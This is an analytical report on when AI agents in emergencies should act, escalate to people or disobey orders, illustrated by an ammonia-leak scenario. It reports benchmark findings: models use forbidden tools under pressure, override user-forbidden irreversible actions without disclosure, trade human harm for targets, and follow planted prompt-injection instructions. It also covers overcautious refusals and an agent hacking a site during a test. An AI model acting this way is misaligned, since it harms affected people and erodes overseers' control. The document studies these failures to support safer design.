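All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their starting points were very different. The table gives each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which a fitted line predicts that the model escalates half the time. The last column gives the cost ratio that would make this threshold correct.

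| Model | Implicit threshold | An error costs as much as asking this many times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio is high enough |

For the last two models, the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so they would usually hand over even decisions they would always get right.

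The prompts in these runs didn't specify how bad errors would be, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a plant that installs one of these models also adopts the model's assumption about how bad errors are, and nobody at the plant may know what that assumption is. It can't be predicted from the model's size or maker. For example, replacing GPT-5-mini with the smaller GPT-5-nano would make the agent far less likely to act.

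To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, the researchers stopped telling them how accurate they were and found which stated accuracy would have produced the same rate of escalation. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some toxic comments. An agent that seems calibrated over a year of routine work might therefore be badly calibrated in an emergency.

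The researchers then tried to correct the thresholds. They told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, let them reason longer, or did both. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when the signal was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
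| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the cost ratio and more reasoning. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less, and the cost ratio alone helped little. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The extra reasoning would also take up time in an emergency.

Further training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples was more effective. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. When the cost was worded as it had been in training, the model then made the right choice in every test case, including those about films, which the training had left out.

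Without the signal, accuracy fell to about 84%. The trained model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure it used, usually between 75 and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model chose, because when an error is fifty times as bad as asking, almost any guess leads to the right choice. At a ratio of four, where the guess matters, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time.

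An ordinary program could do that arithmetic without any training. Estimating how likely the agent is to be right is harder, because nobody states that probability in a real emergency. At the ammonia store, it comes from the detectors' known error rates. A plant without such rates needs records of how often the agent was right in similar situations. The study also used choices between two options, with fixed costs and no deadline, and its models are no longer current, so the thresholds in the table shouldn't be applied to newer models.

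### Asking for help partway through a task

Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, lets an agent hand over a task partway through. As a small model writes an answer, a separate calculation updates the probability that the finished answer will be right, using signs of uncertainty such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the next word. If the probability of a right answer falls below a threshold, a larger model takes over.

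In Shaikh's simulation, a rule for handing over tasks worked better when it accounted for the option of waiting for one more word, which provides more evidence at almost no cost. The more obvious rule only compared the cost of handing over now with the cost of finishing alone. It set the first threshold at 83%, but the small model's chance of success before any evidence was only 60%, so the system handed over 62% of tasks after the first word. With the rule that accounted for waiting, the system handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, at lower cost.

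There is less reason to wait for more evidence at the ammonia store, where another minute with the valve closed has an expected loss of 4 and a call has a loss of only 1. The agent should call first and keep collecting evidence while the phone rings.

Shaikh also tested the method on 257 programming tasks with two real models. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. When used together, the small model handed a task to the large one as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%. This happened on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. Together the models solved 74.7% and wrote slightly less text in total than the small model would have written alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over produced about 40% more text with the same accuracy.

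The method fails when the agent is confident and wrong. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. Disguising 30% of the failures this way cut accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. It also cut the handover rate from 47% to 37%, even though the agent needed more help. In the programming test, the large model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong. An engineer relying only on the agent's faulty detector would be in the same position as the large model.

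This is one researcher's work, and the real test was a single run with one pair of models. It also used a fixed threshold instead of the rule that did best in the simulation. The helper was another model, which is always available, whereas a person may be busy.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco while hundreds of Waymo robotaxis were driving there. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but when the software is uncertain, the car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go and waits for a reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car rather than driving it, and that the car normally proceeds once it has the advice.

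According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the first traffic lights went dark around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo points out that not all the stops were at dark traffic lights and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo had said earlier, in *Autonomously navigating the real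 world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The city's account is less favourable. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

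#### Why the requests formed a backlog

Waymo says too many cars requested remote help at once, though outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. The company told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts Waymo's whole fleet at more than 2,500 cars. Even if every assistant had been on duty, each would have covered about 36 cars. Waymo declined to give the hearing its actual ratio of cars to assistants.

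Soon after the blackout, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue of requests from cars might have made matters worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car might have been useless until another moved. A system that treats every request separately can't tell which car to free first. Waymo hasn't published enough to confirm or rule this out.

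The same thing could happen with the ammonia store's engineer. Suppose she covered five such stores, an earthquake set off detectors at all of them, and she handled the calls one at a time, at 4 minutes each. The fifth store would wait 20 minutes. With its valve closed, its expected cost would rise from 107 to 171. With the valve open, it would rise from 161 to 481, and shutting down without asking her would have been better. A threshold that is right for one agent can therefore be wrong when many agents use it at once.

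Waymo's cars also did harm by waiting. The Cruise robotaxi in 2023 should have stayed where it was until a person had checked, but a Waymo car that stayed in an intersection could block a fire truck. Smith writes that a car arguably shouldn't count as highly automated if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. A car that may have to wait for an answer should first find a safe place to wait.

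#### Criticism of the response

Philip Koopman, whose account of the Cruise crash was discussed earlier, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo couldn't support so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that a power cut in California was "not an edge case". Roy (2025) reports that both want large fleets to meet extra permit requirements.

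Waymo's own timeline partly supports Koopman. The company knew about dark signals from noon, and it took about 55 minutes to suspend service after the requests surged. The cars were apparently coping until 5 p.m., though, and stopping at noon would have stranded passengers for no clear reason. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted to finish trips in progress, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. But a limit on how long cars waited for confirmation would have triggered the suspension regardless of those estimates.

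Each car's request was reasonable on its own. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. But the requests on 20 December all had the same cause, much like the copies of a single alarm in the ammonia case. One person could have told every car in the district that the power was out, which could have made many of the separate answers unnecessary.

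#### What changed afterwards

According to its filing, Waymo has since built an alert that sounds when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company's Chinmay Jain says cars that have received notice of an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for prioritizing urgent problems.

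Giving the cars information about the blackout is better than lowering the confidence threshold at which they proceed, because the information justifies higher confidence. A lower threshold would also have shortened the queue, but it would have sent cars through dark intersections in heavy traffic when their confidence was low. However, providing information helps only with the kind of event that Waymo's engineers have prepared for.

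Other events have since caused similar trouble. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on 4 July. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards against blocking first responders. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company suspended service again in November because its cars were blocking flooded intersections. None of these events was a blackout, so they don't show that the new system failed.

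Most of the figures come from Waymo, which was slow to release them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January Waymo refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It published the number three weeks later. By the March hearing, it still hadn't said how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

### When the person agrees too easily

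Calling a person helps only if that person judges the case independently. An engineer with automation bias may trust the agent without checking. The Straits Times mentions a simulated emergency in which students followed robots away from the fire exits. It also cites two academics at the Wharton business school who use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own.

The ammonia figures so far assume that the engineer always judges correctly. If she instead ordered a shutdown every time the agent called, the call would only add delay. Closing the valve and calling would then cost 427 on average, more than the 400 for shutting down without her.

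It would be worse if she dismissed a real leak and had the valve reopened, because the leak would then do another 11,600 of harm before the day shift arrived. If she did this in more than about 13% of real leaks, an immediate shutdown would do less harm on average than calling her. If the valve stayed closed until morning even after she dismissed the alarm, that threshold would rise to about 75%. The plan should therefore keep the valve closed until someone has measured the air, even if the engineer is confident that there is no leak.

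Speed makes independent judgement harder. The Straits Times describes an eight-month study at a US technology company in which generative AI raised productivity but also led to fatigue and weaker decisions. An engineer who receives forty well-written recommendations an hour from an agent will probably approve them all. Airlines have had some success training pilots in how their automation can fail and having them occasionally fly by hand. A plant could similarly include cases in its drills where the agent is wrong.

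### What a handover message must contain

Some of the clearest messages during the San Francisco blackout came from the mayor. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reproduces his texts to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m. he wrote that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire, and named the block where it was happening.

The replies were less useful. Mawakana answered his first reports with a thumbs-up emoji, which didn't tell him whether anyone had moved the cars. At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that all the locations were clear and had been since before 7. Until then, the city may have been planning around obstructions that no longer existed. A handover needs a reply that confirms who has taken over the decision and what they will do.

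When one model hands over to another, Shaikh's method passes on the partial reasoning, the intermediate results, the record of tools used and what they returned, and any evidence retrieved. A larger model can read all that in seconds, but an engineer woken at night can't. She needs a short message, with the full record available if she wants it. For the ammonia store, it might read:

> You have until 02:18 to decide whether to shut down the ammonia store. Detector A has been in alarm since 02:09. Detector B has read normal throughout. Nobody has checked the store in person. The agent closed the valve at 02:10, which slows a leak but does not stop it. A text in the site manager's name says a sensor test is under way and forbids a shutdown. The agent has not confirmed who sent it. The estimated chance of a leak, from the detectors alone, is about 20%. If you do not answer by 02:18, the agent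 will call your deputy and keep the valve closed.

The message opens with the decision and its deadline, because the engineer can't judge what matters until she knows what she has to decide. It gives the evidence for and against a leak but leaves out the automatic message, which only repeats detector A. It includes the text from the supposed manager because the engineer may be able to check it with one phone call. It also lists what the agent has already done, so that she doesn't assume the valve is still open.

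The estimate comes after the readings so that she can form her own view first. This order is a guess at how to reduce automation bias and needs testing with real operators. A bare "20%" could mislead her by sounding low enough to ignore, so the message could add the consequences of each kind of error.

If several agents have the same problem, they should send one joint message. After an earthquake, the engineer with five stores needs a single list that shows which valves are closed and which store is in most danger, and she needs a working line of communication. During the blackout, the mayor reached a Waymo executive almost at once, while his emergency staff were on hold. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Waymo's Sam Cooper said at the March hearing that the company now keeps a line of communication open for large events.

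## Conflicting orders and pressure to break rules

The agent at the ammonia store has passed on the text sent in the site manager's name, but it still has to decide what to do about it before the engineer answers. Evidence about the gas can help the agent judge whether a sensor test is under way, as the text claims, but not whether it has to obey the order not to shut down.

### How to rank orders

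The agent should start with the limits its designers set beforehand, because no order that arrives during the emergency can change them. Next, it should check who sent the order. Anyone can type a name at the top of a text, so the agent should use a channel the sender doesn't control, such as a call back to the number in the emergency plan. Then it should check whether the sender has the authority to give that order. A real site manager may have the right to postpone maintenance but not to overrule the duty engineer about a shutdown.

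Two verified people can still give conflicting orders about something both have the authority to decide. A rule set in advance should determine whose order takes priority. If there isn't one, the agent should take a holding action and give both orders to a person who can choose between them.

An agent should ignore how urgent an order sounds when deciding its rank. Anyone can use urgent wording, and a sender without authority has more reason to use it than one with authority. An urgent message can still be evidence about the deadline. If a guard writes that a wall will collapse in ten minutes, the agent may have only ten minutes left, but the warning doesn't give the guard the right to order a shutdown.

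The ranking of authority should have few levels. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, cites results from ManyIH-Bench, which tests models on instructions with up to 12 levels of authority. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% of the tasks right. GPT-5.4 got 39.5%, although it scores above 99% on tests with two levels. Accuracy fell as the number of levels grew. It also fell by about eight points when the test expressed the same ranking as scores instead of ranks, which shouldn't affect a model that understands the ranking. Where possible, a plant should therefore use ordinary software to determine which order ranks highest and give the language model only the result.

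### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying towards the same point at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals, told the crew to climb. The Boeing's system told its crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, and all 71 people on board died.

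The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had given priority to the same source. The two devices had coordinated their commands, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller's plan would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because the crews resolved the conflict differently, and neither knew which source the other was obeying.

The German investigators found that the international rules on the device were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the device even when a controller orders the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

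The controller didn't know what the devices had commanded. He repeated his order more urgently, but he had learned nothing new, so the repetition gave the Tupolev's crew no further reason to believe him.

The device has priority because it measures one thing directly, reacts within seconds and coordinates with the other aircraft. A language model that estimates a 20% chance of a leak from conflicting inputs has none of these advantages, so the device's priority does not show that machines in general should overrule people. At the ammonia store, the closest equivalent to the device is a conventional controller that closes the valve when a detector goes off.

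### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The companies that make the models have their own rankings of instructions. OpenAI's ranking, called the chain of command, is in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should give priority to those with higher authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the application, then the user's. Text that reaches the model through a tool, such as a web page or an email, has no authority by default.

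OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version updates the chain of command and includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi writes that the order of authority is essentially unchanged, but that manipulation by third parties is now listed as a separate risk. OpenAI (2025) had treated malicious instructions hidden in a website as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal.

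The principle that the model should control the side effects of its actions is now at the user's level, so a user can explicitly override it. It isn't clear how much difference this makes, since users could already authorize a good deal. But a plant should use limits set in software, rather than this principle, to keep the ammonia valve in a safe state.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude, and those businesses above users, though not as a strict hierarchy. Under it, Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information rather than as orders. Claude should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. If another AI agent relays an approval it has no right to give, Claude should treat the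 message as a report that someone approved, rather than as the approval itself. Requests to be more careful need less scrutiny than requests to drop a safeguard.

Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but both approaches lead the agent to handle the manager's text in much the same way. The text arrives through a messaging tool, so the agent should treat it as information about what someone wants. Neither company's document guarantees that a model will do this. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully reflect the updated guidelines.

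### Working out the manager's text

In the illustrative ammonia case, the order in the text is easy to handle because it forbids a full shutdown, which only the duty engineer may order anyway. The agent can comply without giving anything up and pass the order on to her.

The claim about a sensor test needs more thought. If a test is under way, it could explain the detectors' readings, which would then give no information about a leak. The chance of a leak would return from 20% to the 2% it was before any signal arrived. If the text is a forgery, the agent can leave the estimate at 20%. Let g be the probability that the text is genuine. The chance of a leak is then:

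0.02g + 0.20(1 − g)

The agent should call the engineer in either case, because even at 2%, doing nothing until the day shift has an expected cost of 240 (all costs are in thousands of euros). It only has to decide whether to close the valve first. For a chance of a leak p, the expected costs are:

call with the valve open: 1 + 800p

close the valve and call: 11 + 480p

Closing the valve is better when 320p is more than 10, which means p is above about 3.1%. This is true unless the agent is at least about 94% sure that the text is genuine.

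| Probability that the text is genuine | Chance of a leak | Call, valve open | Close the valve and call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 161 | 107 |
| 50% | 11% | 89 | 64 |
| 90% | 3.8% | 31 | 29 |
| 100% | 2% | 17 | 21 |

The threshold is high because trusting a forged text does much more harm than doubting a genuine one. An agent that closes the valve when the text is genuine loses about 4 on average, while one that leaves it open because of a forgery loses an average of 54.

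An agent could easily be more than 94% sure that the text is genuine, because most texts in a manager's name are. But most of those were sent on ordinary days, when people had little reason to forge one. An attacker can choose when to send a text, so one that arrives during an alarm and gives a harmless explanation for it deserves more suspicion than a routine text.

The two leak probabilities are also simplifications, and they may both be too low, which would strengthen the case for closing the valve. Even if the manager wrote the text, he could be wrong about which detector is being tested or not know that the test ended an hour ago, so the chance of a leak could be above 2%. A forger might want a real leak to go unnoticed, which would put the chance above 20%.

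The engineer can check the text by phoning the manager on the number in the plan while the valve is closed. Better still, the plant could require staff to register every sensor test in the control system before starting it. The agent could then look up the test itself, and a text that mentioned an unregistered test would be a warning sign.

### If the text also forbade closing the valve

Suppose the text had also ordered the agent to leave the valve open. While the sender is unverified, the agent should still treat the text as evidence rather than a binding order, and close the valve unless it is about 94% sure.

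An agent should demand more proof that an order is real when it would lose more by obeying a forged one. For a 20% chance of a leak, the table compares several possible orders with the agent's best option, which is to close the valve and call.

| Forged order | Extra expected cost of obeying |
|---|---|
| Close the valve and call the engineer | 0 |
| Do not shut down | 0 |
| Leave the valve open, but call | 54 |
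| Shut down at once | 293 |
| Do nothing until the day shift | 2,293 |

The most dangerous order is to do nothing and call nobody. An emergency plan can rule out this order completely, since a call adds only 1 to the loss and no manager has a good reason to forbid it. The loss of zero for "do not shut down" depends on the engineer. If she trusted a forged order and dismissed a real leak, the loss could be very large, so the agent has to state in the handover message that the sender is unconfirmed.

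Once someone has verified the manager and confirmed the test, the conflict largely disappears. At a 2% chance of a leak, leaving the valve open, as the manager ordered, has a slightly lower expected loss than closing it.

The hard case is a verified manager who orders the valve kept open and gives no reason, or a bad one. If the chance of a leak is 20%, the average loss from obeying him is 54 higher than from closing the valve. The plan has to specify whether he has the authority to give that order, because the agent shouldn't decide this for itself. The safer rule is that nobody may order the valve kept open by message while a detector is in alarm, unless a registered test explains the alarm or someone has measured the air. This rule will sometimes block a manager who is right, with a loss of about 10 each time.

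### When two legitimate instructions conflict

An agent can also receive genuine instructions that contradict each other. Many agents store notes on a user's preferences, called memory, and load procedures that a developer has written for particular tasks, called skills. At the ammonia store, the agent might have a note in memory never to close a valve without asking, while its skill for gas alarms requires it to close the valve at once.

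Pandey wrote 52 such conflicts and ran them on three open models, for 1,383 completed runs. In each run, a memory and a skill contradicted each other, nothing gave either priority, and a vague request such as "Initiate the deployment process" started the task. A program recorded which source the model followed. In the most serious conflicts, which concerned permission, one source forbade an action that the other required, such as changing a company's database without approval.

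The models handled permission conflicts in opposite ways. The table shows the share of these conflicts in which each model took the action that the user's memory had forbidden.

| Model | No stated priority | Skill text moved next to the request | Told that skills always take priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28% | 23% | 90% |

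The rise from 28% to 90% came from a general sentence about priority that mentioned neither safety nor permissions. A developer might add such a sentence to settle disagreements about server addresses and unknowingly remove the user's protection against irreversible actions. The rule adopted after Überlingen is narrow, covering one device, one kind of command and one kind of danger. A plant should write its rules as narrowly, with separate priorities for facts, methods and permissions, and let a prohibition on an irreversible action stand until a person lifts it.

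The models also didn't always follow a stated priority. Pandey's abstract reports that the two stronger models still disobeyed it 3 to 10% of the time, but the full results range from 0 to 17% depending on the type of conflict. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the priority in about 60% of the conflicts over facts and methods. In these two types of conflict, all three models also followed the skill more often when its text was closer to the request, although a text's position doesn't indicate its authority.

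In 89% of all runs, the model disclosed nothing about the conflict, and 98.8% of the 887 runs in which a model acted through a tool included no text at all. The second figure may overstate the problem because each test was a single exchange, and an agent in use often writes a report after it sees the tool's result. That report comes too late, however, if the action was irreversible. GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask in 31 baseline runs but in only 11 when it had the priority rule, so the rule also made it less likely to hand the conflict to a person.

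One author wrote and reviewed all the cases, each percentage comes from at most 39 runs, and the models are small or old by current standards. The exact rates shouldn't be applied to newer models, but the practical lesson doesn't depend on them. Before an emergency, software should compare the stored notes with the procedures and ask someone to settle any contradictions.

### False urgency as an attack

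An attacker using prompt injection may impersonate a senior person or fake an official system notice, and claim there is no time to check. This tactic works on people too. It is harder to recognize in an emergency, because genuine messages are also urgent and the agent has a real reason to hurry.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether the tone of an attacker's instruction affects whether a model follows it. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, carried out 20 office tasks in which the first tool result contained such an instruction. The model followed it in 12 of the 20 tasks when the text sounded urgent and official, and in 5 when it was neutral. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Text that gave the model a new role worked more often than urgent text, in 15 of the 20 tasks.

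Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an attack that used the urgent wording. It resisted some of these attacks, but it also called fewer tools, so it often never saw the planted text. An agent at a plant can't protect itself that way because it has to read its inputs.

The best protection works even when the agent fails to recognize a lie. If the agent's powers are fixed in software, a convincing forgery can't authorize a shutdown, even if it shifts the estimate. The deadline should come from a clock and the plant's own estimate of how fast harm grows, so that a message can't shorten it. If an unverified sender asks the agent to skip a check because time is short, the agent should report the request to the engineer as suspicious.

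### Breaking rules under pressure

An agent may also break a rule without being told to, because the permitted way of doing its job has stopped working. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 979 invented scenarios about computer security, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves. In each, the model had a task and two tools for it, one safe and one forbidden, with a clear warning about the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so the model could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

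If the task remained unfinished, the model received up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last. The six kinds of pressure included money, threats to replace the model, and time. Messages about time moved the deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour, and described growing losses from delay. The messages also came from increasingly senior sources, from automatic notices up to top executives.

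*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports that models used a forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% by the end of the runs with pressure. OpenAI's o3 did best, going from 2.2% to 10.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. The models used the forbidden tools even though, when asked, they classified them as unsafe more than 99% of the time.

Much of the models' restraint depended on the forbidden tool's name. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning, o3's rate of using it rose from 10.5% to 40.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 47.1%. Plant engineers usually give tools neutral names, so the higher figures are probably more relevant.

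The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% doesn't measure the effect of pressure alone. A model counts as having broken the rule if it used the forbidden tool at any point. Without pressure messages, it had up to 12 turns. With all of them, it had up to 156, and the safe tool failed every time. Some models might have used the forbidden tool after that many errors even without a deadline. But Sehwag and colleagues found that many violations came as soon as the pressure began, so the messages probably had an effect of their own. The averages also combine all six kinds of pressure, so they don't isolate the effect of urgency.

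The pressure only partly resembles that of a real emergency. The messages describe a deadline, but the time a model spends thinking doesn't count against it. The deadline is also just under an hour, which is long compared with the 4 minutes the engineer takes to answer. The models have no conflicting evidence to weigh. The scenarios also make the forbidden tool clearly harmful, so using it is clearly wrong, whereas breaking a rule in a real emergency might save someone.

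The most realistic part of the scenario is that the safe tool fails. Suppose the agent at the ammonia store tries to call the engineer, but the phone system keeps returning an error. If the agent also has access to the shutdown command, the tool that works is the one it is forbidden to use. The simplest remedy is to withhold that command. The plan should also include a second way to reach a person, so that the agent can follow the rules without getting stuck.

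### Goals against harm

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests a related weakness. It gives a model the role of a manager with a target to meet, such as a higher crop yield. The model must choose between meeting the target in a way that harms people and missing it to avoid the harm. In a second, otherwise similar set of cases, the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects, so the sensible choice is to meet the target. The main test had 1,428 cases of the first kind and 1,012 of the second.

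The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction that only the goal mattered.

| Model | Avoided harm to people | Met the target at the expense of objects | Avoided harm to people when told only the goal mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

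No model did well on both kinds of case. Those that protected people also tended to protect furniture, which suggests that they avoided anything labelled as damage, regardless of how much it mattered. An agent with this habit might refuse to close a valve because doing so would cause €10,000 of damage, even though it would protect people.

The models broadly agreed with human judges when asked to rate the harm in each option. They failed because they gave the target too much weight, and a single sentence made this much worse in some of them. A plant's instructions to its agent should therefore never describe production as all that matters, and the people who write them should check how the agent behaves when an order emphasizes the target.

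The pressure in these cases comes from describing the harm as small and hard to trace, mentioning that competitors do the same, and threatening the system with termination if it misses the target. None of the cases has a deadline, so the pressure differs from that of an emergency. The model had to pick one of two options, and the researchers counted a refusal to choose as an error. At the ammonia store, the agent can close the valve and call someone, which is better than either extreme.

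Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how late-2026 models behave. Some evidence suggests the underlying problem remains. As CNA notes, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. That agent broke rules in pursuit of a goal, but it is unclear from this case whether time pressure contributed.

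### When obedience causes the harm

A reasonable objection is that an agent can also cause a disaster by following orders. The Tupolev's crew obeyed a controller who had the authority to direct them. GPT-OSS-20B followed its priority rule and took irreversible actions that the user had forbidden. The people who write a rule can't foresee every situation, and an agent that always follows a bad rule will repeat the same mistake in every plant that uses the agent.

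OpenAI accepts part of this. According to Infobae, the company takes faithfulness to human intent to mean understanding what people want and using judgement where that understanding is incomplete, rather than obeying to the letter. This works well when the agent can ask, but it is riskier when there is no time, because the agent then has to use the same poor evidence that caused the difficulty to guess what people would want. If it had counted one alarm twice, for example, it would wrongly conclude that it should break the rule against shutting down.

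If an agent is allowed to break rules in exceptional cases, an attacker can also get it to break them by persuading it that the case is exceptional, without having to impersonate the manager.

Disobedience should be allowed more readily when people can still correct the agent afterward. They can if it declines an order, or takes a reversible action within its own powers and reports it at once, but not if it exceeds its powers to do something irreversible. Refusing an order can also have irreversible effects, though, if the order was to stop a leak.

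Designers can write the remaining exceptions into the rules, as aviation did for a command that would endanger the aircraft. Each exception should depend on a measurement or a named person's decision, so that the agent's reasoning or a stranger's message can't trigger it. At the ammonia store, for example, the plan could let a verified manager keep the valve open during a registered test, but cancel that permission automatically if a guard presses an alarm button inside the building. The controller would then close the valve at a cost of 10, and the manager could explain to the engineer why he thinks it should be open.

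## Testing an agent before trusting it

Before the plant lets the ammonia agent close a valve, someone has to check that it behaves as planned. The test has to give the agent working controls, real or simulated, and record what it does with them. Asking it questions isn't enough, since many models in PropensityBench used tools that they themselves classified as unsafe.

The test also has to record when each action takes effect, and count both false alarms and missed emergencies.

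### A simulated break-in

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a test for agents that respond to break-ins to a company's computer network. In each episode, an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password, uses the password, moves to another computer, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. The attacker is also a language model, but a program restricts it to moves that fit the scenario.

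The defending agent has 15 steps. It can investigate by searching logs or opening emails and alerts. It can contain the attack by cutting a computer off from the network, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. It finishes by submitting a report. The attack continues while the agent investigates, so waiting for better evidence allows more harm, as it does at the ammonia store. Each piece of evidence has a label showing how trustworthy its source is, and some pieces contain planted instructions.

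An agent that writes "I should isolate this computer" but never does so gets no credit for containment. A program that knows the right answer checks every action, so the results don't depend on another model's opinion. The main measurements are:

- how often the agent acts, meaning the share of episodes with at least one containment action
- how often it acts wrongly, meaning the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action
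- the average step at which it first acts
- how often it checks first, meaning the share of containment actions that follow a look at trusted evidence about the target
- the number of wrong containment actions for each right one

Each of four models played 40 episodes.

| Model | Acted | Acted wrongly | First action at step | Checked first | Wrong actions per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
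| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% | 0.44 |

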